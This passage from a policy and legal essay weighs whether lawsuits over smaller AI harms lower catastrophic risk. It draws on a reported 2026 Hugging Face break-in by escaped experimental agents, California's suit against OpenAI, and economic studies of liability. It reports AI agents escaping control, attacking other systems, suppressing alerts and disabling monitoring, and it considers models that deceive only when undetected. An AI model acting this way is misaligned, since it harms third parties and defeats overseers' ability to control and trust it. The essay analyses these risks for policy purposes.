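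OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other developers have the same problem, OpenAI can argue that it followed normal industry practice. That argument helps less if the court decides the whole industry has been careless.

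The complaint also discusses harm that hasn't happened. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state fears agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. But the state cites these dangers to argue that the judge should order better safeguards. None of the remedies in the complaint's title is a payment based on the size of the catastrophe OpenAI might have caused.

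Barmann reported that the state wants monetary damages. The complaint's title instead lists civil penalties, abatement (an order to remove the nuisance), an injunction and other equitable relief. According to Boone, Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging.

Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 for each violation. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If the judge instead counted each misled customer, and there were a million of them, it would be $2.5 billion. The statute directs judges to consider the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's wealth, so a judge choosing a penalty below the maximum could take into account the danger of a worse outcome. That would be a small step towards near-miss damages. It would not require proof of malice, and the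 constitutional tests would differ somewhat from those for punitive awards by juries. But a single incident that nearly killed everyone might count as only one violation, with a maximum penalty of $2,500.

Making OpenAI surrender its profits would remove a reason to neglect safety, but only if the state usually catches developers that do so. A developer with an even chance of being caught would still keep half its savings on average. The amount surrendered also depends on what the developer gained, so it would be the same whether the neglect risked a minor data breach or the end of civilisation.

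Abatement could do more, because a court can require a company to pay to remove a danger before it hurts more people. In *People v. ConAgra*, a California lead paint case, a trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to make homes safe. In its complaint against OpenAI, the state says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments, and an abatement order could shift that cost to the company. A judge could even order the $2 billion precaution that the developer in the running example refuses to buy, but would need a regulator's knowledge of what works.

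### Months to file, years to judge

State officials responded quickly to the Hugging Face attack. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had told OpenAI to keep all its evidence. The Alabama Attorney General's Office then demanded information, as it announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

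| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 0 |
| OpenAI says its models were responsible | 21 July | 10 |
| Attorneys general demand that OpenAI keep evidence | by 4 August | 24 |
| Alabama announces a subpoena | 24 August | 44 |
| LASST sues | 29 September | 80 |
| California sues | 16 November | 128 |

Four months is fast for a state lawsuit about a new technology, but developers release new models at about the same pace. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, dates the release of Fable 5.2 to 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days of California's filing. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, and the state says those now in development are drastically more advanced than anything on the market.

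A judgment will take much longer. The Murphy Oil case settled 17 months after Hurricane Katrina, which was quick for a large case, but a developer releasing a model every five months would release three more in that time. The lead-paint case, which relied on public nuisance as California's suit against OpenAI does, took far longer. Santa Clara County first sued in 2000, the case went to trial in 2013, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

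A delay of a few years does little by itself to weaken the threat of damages. The larger problem is that a catastrophe might close the courts before judgment. If the annual chance of this is 1%, a company facing a three-year wait can discount its expected payment by about 3%. If the annual chance is 20%, the discount is almost half. Delay therefore matters most to people who think catastrophe is likely and near, and they also have the most reason to want a deterrent.

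Delay is more damaging when nobody knows what the law requires. Developers can take near-miss damages into account before the first case if a legislature has already enacted them. But if judges have to work out what reasonable care means, developers must wait for their decisions, and a ruling in 2029 about how OpenAI should have contained its models in 2026 may offer little guidance on the models of 2029. A judge can grant a temporary injunction sooner, but has to do so before hearing all the evidence.

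### Incidents that nobody notices

In 2026, AI agents escaped control, broke into other people's computers and attacked their own developer. Everyone survived and could sue. These events refute the most pessimistic version of the skeptics' view, in which an AI system gives no sign of escaping control until it has already won.

But supporters and skeptics of liability could both have predicted these incidents. Skeptics who share Filan's worry expect systems of limited ability to fail in obvious ways, and are concerned about later systems that are better at judging when they will get caught. If a supporter and a skeptic both thought there was a 90% chance that the systems of 2026 would cause incidents like these, seeing them gives neither a reason to change their mind about the systems of 2030.

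The record is also incomplete, because it contains only the incidents that somebody detected and disclosed. OpenAI missed the Hugging Face attack until the victim reported it, and the Australian government did not know about the Medicare breach for about three months. According to Boone, California's complaint cites findings that agents inside OpenAI were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and it cites the company's own finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Developers also have reasons not to disclose the incidents they do detect.

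These failures of detection show that the smaller harm can happen and still not reach court, leaving the developer no more liable for the danger than if there had been no warning. They don't show that an AI system has successfully hidden a plan to seize power. If reported incidents become rarer as models improve, a court that hears only the cases people discover would have trouble telling whether developers had solved the problem or the models had become better at avoiding notice.

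## Whether suits over smaller harms lower the risk of the worst ones

A developer pays for a smaller harm when a victim notices it, traces it to the developer and wins in court. Whether this makes extinction less likely depends on what developers do to avoid paying again. They may take precautions that also guard against catastrophe, or respond in ways that leave the largest risk unchanged or increase it.

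### Evidence from oil wells and toxic waste

Companies take more care when they have more to lose. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas law that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape the cost of environmental damage by going bankrupt. From March 2002, each producer had to post a bond, a form of insurance against damage it couldn't pay for, when it renewed its annual licence. The state assigned the renewal months, so producers could not delay the requirement by choosing a later month.

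Small producers reacted most. About 15% of companies that had been operating before 1997 left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 9% the year before. The share was 28% among the smallest fifth of companies and 7% among the largest fifth. Departing companies had been abandoning about 16 "orphan" wells a month, and Boomhower found that the number fell to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by about 69% relative to the number of active rigs, or by 51% when he used Louisiana as a comparison.

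Some of the improvement came from better practices and some from bad drillers closing. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based premiums partly on a driller's safety record, and the drillers with the worst records left the market. Large drillers' violations hardly changed. A large AI developer resembles a large driller in an ordinary accident, but in a $5 trillion disaster every developer resembles a small driller, because none could pay for the damage. If a bond requirement drove a developer out, there might be no richer and safer company to take over its work.

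Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the opposite direction. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up toxic sites left by an insolvent subsidiary. Some regional appeals courts had already taken the narrow view, so the ruling changed little for plants in those regions. Using data on 6,953 parent companies, Akey and Appel compared those plants with plants in regions where parents had been easier to hold liable.

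Over the next five years, the newly protected plants released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They also did 15–17% less pollution control of the kind that changes the production process, such as modifying equipment. Their use of cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping, did not change, and neither did their output. The effects were largest where the subsidiary was less solvent, as the theory of the judgment-proof company predicts. Akey and Appel reported in a summary of the research that the increase was about as large for chemicals known to cause cancer and other diseases as for other chemicals.

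Both studies are about insolvency, not the absence of courts. Someone could always enforce the law in Texas and in the regions affected by *Bestfoods*, but the amount of money they could reach changed. The studies therefore support the claim that companies take too little care over harm that could bankrupt them. They also mostly measure the same harms that the companies would have to pay for, so they provide little evidence on whether liability for one harm reduces the risk of a different, much larger one.

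The fall in blowouts comes closest to an answer, because blowouts are rarer and more violent than ordinary breaches of the water rules, and both became less common. But drillers are liable for blowouts too. And Boomhower had only statewide totals for blowouts, so he could not check whether small drillers were responsible for the fall.

Companies can also respond to liability by moving the danger to somebody poorer. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil and gas companies often transfer low-revenue wells, and that these wells are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. The new owners produce similar amounts from the wells but are less likely to plug them. The data come from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania (Ford School of Public Policy, *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*, 2026).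 An AI developer could similarly put its riskiest project into a separate company with few assets. A bond would discourage this if the new company had to post one too.

### Fixing only what leads to lawsuits

A company can reduce lawsuits by preventing the small failures that cause them, without reducing the large risk. Suppose the developer in the running example has a 10% chance of causing the $10 billion accident, instead of 1%. It could spend $1.3 billion to retrain its system, which would halve that risk along with the risks of bankrupting harm and extinction. Retraining would save the developer $1.5 billion, so it would be worth doing. The developer could instead spend $100 million on a filter that prevents nine-tenths of the $10 billion accidents and none of the larger ones. The filter would save it $900 million.

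The developer does best by buying only the filter. Once the filter is in place, retraining would save $1.05 billion, which is less than it costs. If the filter didn't exist, the fear of lawsuits would have halved the risk of extinction. The filter also prevents most of the accidents that might have warned everyone else.

Weil designed near-miss damages partly to deal with companies that prevent small accidents without lowering the risk of catastrophe. Under his formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, such a company expects to pay the same punitive damages as before.

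This would work for the bankrupting harm in the example. The developer doesn't bear $4 billion of that expected loss, and a court could charge for it by awarding $40 billion after the small accident. If the filter made the accident ten times rarer, the award would rise to $400 billion and the expected charge would still be $4 billion. Retraining would halve the charge, saving the developer another $2 billion. Retraining would then be worth $3.05 billion even with the filter in place, so the developer would buy both.

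It would not work for a large risk of extinction, because the correct award is far more than the developer owns. Any near miss would then cost the developer everything. By cutting the chance of a near miss from 10% to 1%, the filter would reduce the developer's expected loss from about $100 billion to about $10 billion. Near-miss damages would therefore make the filter much more attractive than it is now, even though it wouldn't make anybody safer from extinction.

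Weil also weights each injury by how closely it tracks the risk of catastrophe. To set that weight, a jury has to know which precautions the company would have taken. In his clinical-trial example, engineers could try to retrain the system to be honest, which might halve the risks of both injury and catastrophe. Or the company could have a nurse recruit the patients, which would prevent the injuries but leave the system just as likely to deceive people in its next job. A jury would give the injury a high weight if it assumed the company would retrain the system, but almost none if it assumed the company would use a nurse.

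### Reasons not to look for danger

Developers have to find a danger before they can fix it, but liability gives them some reasons not to look. Ramakrishnan explains that a record of careful testing may help a company show that it took reasonable care. But the same record can help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew about the risk, which can expose the company to punitive damages. Fear of bad publicity discourages testing even without lawsuits. In many other industries, regulators counter these incentives because they can require companies to test chemicals or investigate faults in cars.

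Suppose a test would add $15 million more to a product's value than the test costs. It also has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that carries a 1% risk of a $10 billion accident and would cost $300 million to fix. If the developer knows about the flaw and releases the product without fixing it, a jury will award punitive damages of nine times the compensation. Releasing the product with a known flaw therefore has an expected cost of $1 billion, so a developer that finds the flaw will fix it. The table shows the developer's expected gain or loss from each choice.

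| Choice | No liability | Ordinary liability | Ordinary liability plus $10 billion for failing to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test | gains $15 million | loses $15 million | loses $15 million |
| Skip the test | nothing | loses $10 million | loses $20 million |

Without liability, the developer runs the test to improve its product. It wouldn't spend $300 million on the fix, but it would know about the flaw. With ordinary liability, it skips the test and nobody finds out. If the flaw also carried a one in a million risk of extinction, failing to discover it could be very harmful to everyone else.

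The last column adds extra damages, a remedy that Ramakrishnan suggests legislators consider. The developer would pay them if a plaintiff won and the developer had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harm. In this example, any extra sum above $5 billion would make the developer run the test and then fix the flaw. He suggests similar penalties for developers that don't employ independent investigators. Another penalty would apply after a catastrophe if the developer had failed to use a safety measure that a comparable developer was already using and that might have prevented the harm.

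Replacing negligence with strict liability would be a less reliable remedy. Evidence of carelessness could still increase damages, and evidence that the product caused the harm would hurt the company more, because a plaintiff would need to prove little else.

Extra damages for failing to investigate would probably work against flaws that cause smaller accidents. These damages would do nothing about a flaw whose only serious consequence is extinction, because no plaintiff could win the case needed to impose them. Courts would also have to decide how much investigation is reasonable when nobody knows what to look for. A legal duty to investigate, which Ramakrishnan also wants, would not depend on a plaintiff winning a case.

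### Gambling when ruin is near

Once a company expects a lawsuit to ruin it, its owners have little left to lose. Suppose the developer worth $1 trillion has already caused a disaster and is certain to owe $1.5 trillion when the case ends in two years. It can spend those two years on a careful release that will earn $100 billion, or it can rush out a more powerful system with a 20% chance of earning $1 trillion and an 80% chance of losing $300 billion.

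| Project | Owners' expected wealth with no lawsuit | Owners' expected wealth with the lawsuit | What victims can expect to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful release | $1.1 trillion | nothing | $1.1 trillion |
| Rushed release | $960 billion | $100 billion | $860 billion |

A company facing no lawsuit would choose the careful release, which leaves it $140 billion better off on average. With the lawsuit, all the money from the careful release would go to the victims, while the rushed one would give the owners a one in five chance of keeping $500 billion. If the rushed release also carried a 0.1% risk of extinction, that would reduce the owners' expected gain by only $100 million, but it would add about $80 trillion to everyone else's expected losses.

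Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection. It is less clear whether companies behave this way. Akey and Appel found that the rise in pollution after *Bestfoods* came mainly from plants whose parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. They read this as companies saving money for urgent needs and leaving the risk to others. But they cite several studies of other industries that found no such increase in risk-taking.

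According to Ramakrishnan, a negligence rule would help a little. A company that may still win its case has more to protect, and reckless behaviour before the trial might turn the jury against it. Promising to rescue the company with public money might also reduce the temptation to be reckless, but the directors, who choose the projects, could still expect to lose their wealth and positions if it failed.

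Lenders might be better at restraining a desperate company. *Apex Oil*, a 2008 court decision, made it harder for American companies to shed certain cleanup duties in bankruptcy, so their lenders stood to lose more from pollution. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) finds that affected companies paid more to borrow and that those near bankruptcy polluted less. Lenders to an AI developer might similarly oppose the rushed release, because they would share its losses but not most of its gains. This would work only for a developer that had borrowed heavily, and lenders have no more reason than shareholders to care about the full harm of extinction. Only someone with the power to forbid the release could reliably prevent it.

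### Suits that discourage protection

Some defendants were trying to prevent a larger disaster. *Litigating Catastrophe* (Leach, 2022) examines lawsuits against the US Forest Service over prescribed burns, fires that its staff light deliberately to clear dead wood. For much of the twentieth century the service put out every fire as fast as it could, and the wood that built up probably made later fires worse. Prescribed burns reduce that danger but sometimes escape. One destroyed a residential neighbourhood, and the resulting case reached a federal appeals court in 1995.

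The law treats a prescribed burn more harshly than a decision about how to fight an existing fire. The federal government is immune from negligence suits over policy choices that it leaves to its employees' discretion, and courts usually count decisions made during a wildfire among them. Prescribed burns follow detailed safety rules, which leave the staff less discretion and the government less immunity. The service can therefore increase its exposure to lawsuits by writing better safety rules.

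Leach believes these suits lead to fewer prescribed burns and so to worse wildfires. He knows of no study of the Forest Service itself, but he cites studies of private landowners, which found that those who faced more potential liability carried out fewer burns and had fewer burns escape. He expects the effect on the Forest Service to be stronger because its staff know the law better. It could just as easily be weaker, because a landowner may have to pay damages personally, while the Treasury may pay them for the Forest Service.

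Leach reaches the opposite conclusion about rising sea levels. San Francisco and Oakland sued five large oil companies to pay for sea walls and other protection. Leach thinks such suits probably help, because the government had done little about the risk, the defendants had created it, and the plaintiffs were attacking its underlying cause. Even a failed suit can draw politicians' attention to a danger. He argues for these effects but does not measure them, and he calls his suggestion that the suits made oil companies more willing to accept a carbon tax "pure conjecture". Making the companies pay for sea walls discourages future emissions only if they expect to pay for those emissions too.

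Most lawsuits against AI developers look more like the sea-level suits. The technology is new, the government has been slow to regulate it, and the defendants built the systems that did the harm. But the attack on Hugging Face also resembles an escaped burn. It began as a test of how well models could hack, and developers need such tests to find out how dangerous a model is. If developers respond as landowners did in the studies, suing over such accidents would reduce both escapes and tests.

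Leach proposes that people who reduce a catastrophic risk should be shielded from liability and that insurance should compensate the victims. This would go too far for AI developers, because a developer that owed nothing for a test that went wrong would have less reason to contain the next one. Ramakrishnan's narrower idea is more promising. He suggests that nonprofit safety testers could perhaps be fully exempt, and that many other businesses that help supply AI might be liable only for gross negligence or recklessness. An independent tester earns nothing from releasing a dangerous model, so exempting it would remove a deterrent to useful work while the developer remained liable.

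### Which AI precautions guard against both

There is little direct evidence about which AI precautions guard against both smaller harms and catastrophe, so the table gives a rough judgement of each precaution based on what it does.

| Precaution | Smaller harm it could prevent | Catastrophe it could prevent | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing models during tests | break-ins at other companies | a model escaping human control | yes |
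| Monitoring what customers do | fraud and cyberattacks | attacks on power grids, biological weapons | mostly |
| Delaying or limiting a release | almost any harm from that model | almost any catastrophe from that model | yes, at a high cost |
| Detecting users in distress | suicides | none | no |
| Testing whether a model hides its aims | some fraud and deception | an AI takeover | partly |
| Testing for help with designing viruses | very little | a pandemic | hardly at all |

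The best recent evidence that suits over smaller harms could lower the risk of the worst ones concerns containment. The Hugging Face attack has already led to lawsuits, and stronger barriers would have protected the company's computers whatever the agents were trying to achieve. But a barrier that stops today's agents may not stop a much more capable system, and a developer that thinks only about lawsuits has no reason to build one stronger than it needs to prevent the smaller accidents.

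Limited release can also protect against both kinds of harm. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's April 2026 statement that a new model had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026). This made the model harder to use for both ordinary thieves and attackers of critical infrastructure. But the restriction was voluntary, and nothing shows that fear of lawsuits motivated it.

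The lawsuits over suicides are harder to interpret. Families allege that OpenAI brought forward the release of its GPT-4o model to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day, and that Sam Altman, its chief executive, overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI replied that its tests had covered users' mental health. If the families win, developers may test models for longer before release. The extra testing would be a shared precaution if it covered many kinds of danger, but developers would learn almost nothing about whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon if they studied only conversations with vulnerable users.

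Several developers have since adopted safeguards that screen for signs of mental distress, according to Ramakrishnan. These may prevent suicides, which is a good enough reason to have them. They don't make a catastrophe less likely, and they could make one slightly more likely if a developer moved safety researchers onto this work from problems that nobody sues over. Hiring more researchers would avoid this, but only if enough qualified people were available.

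Ordinary lawsuits give developers the least reason to test whether a model would help someone design a virus, because a terrorist's failed attempts may injure nobody who could sue. Some of the same tests might prevent a poisoning or another limited attack, which would give the developer some reason to run them. The incentive to test for hidden aims is in between. A model that deceives its developer may also deceive customers, who can sue if they lose money and the law recognises their loss. But the developer could satisfy those customers by stopping the lies they notice, which might leave a model that lies only when nobody can tell.
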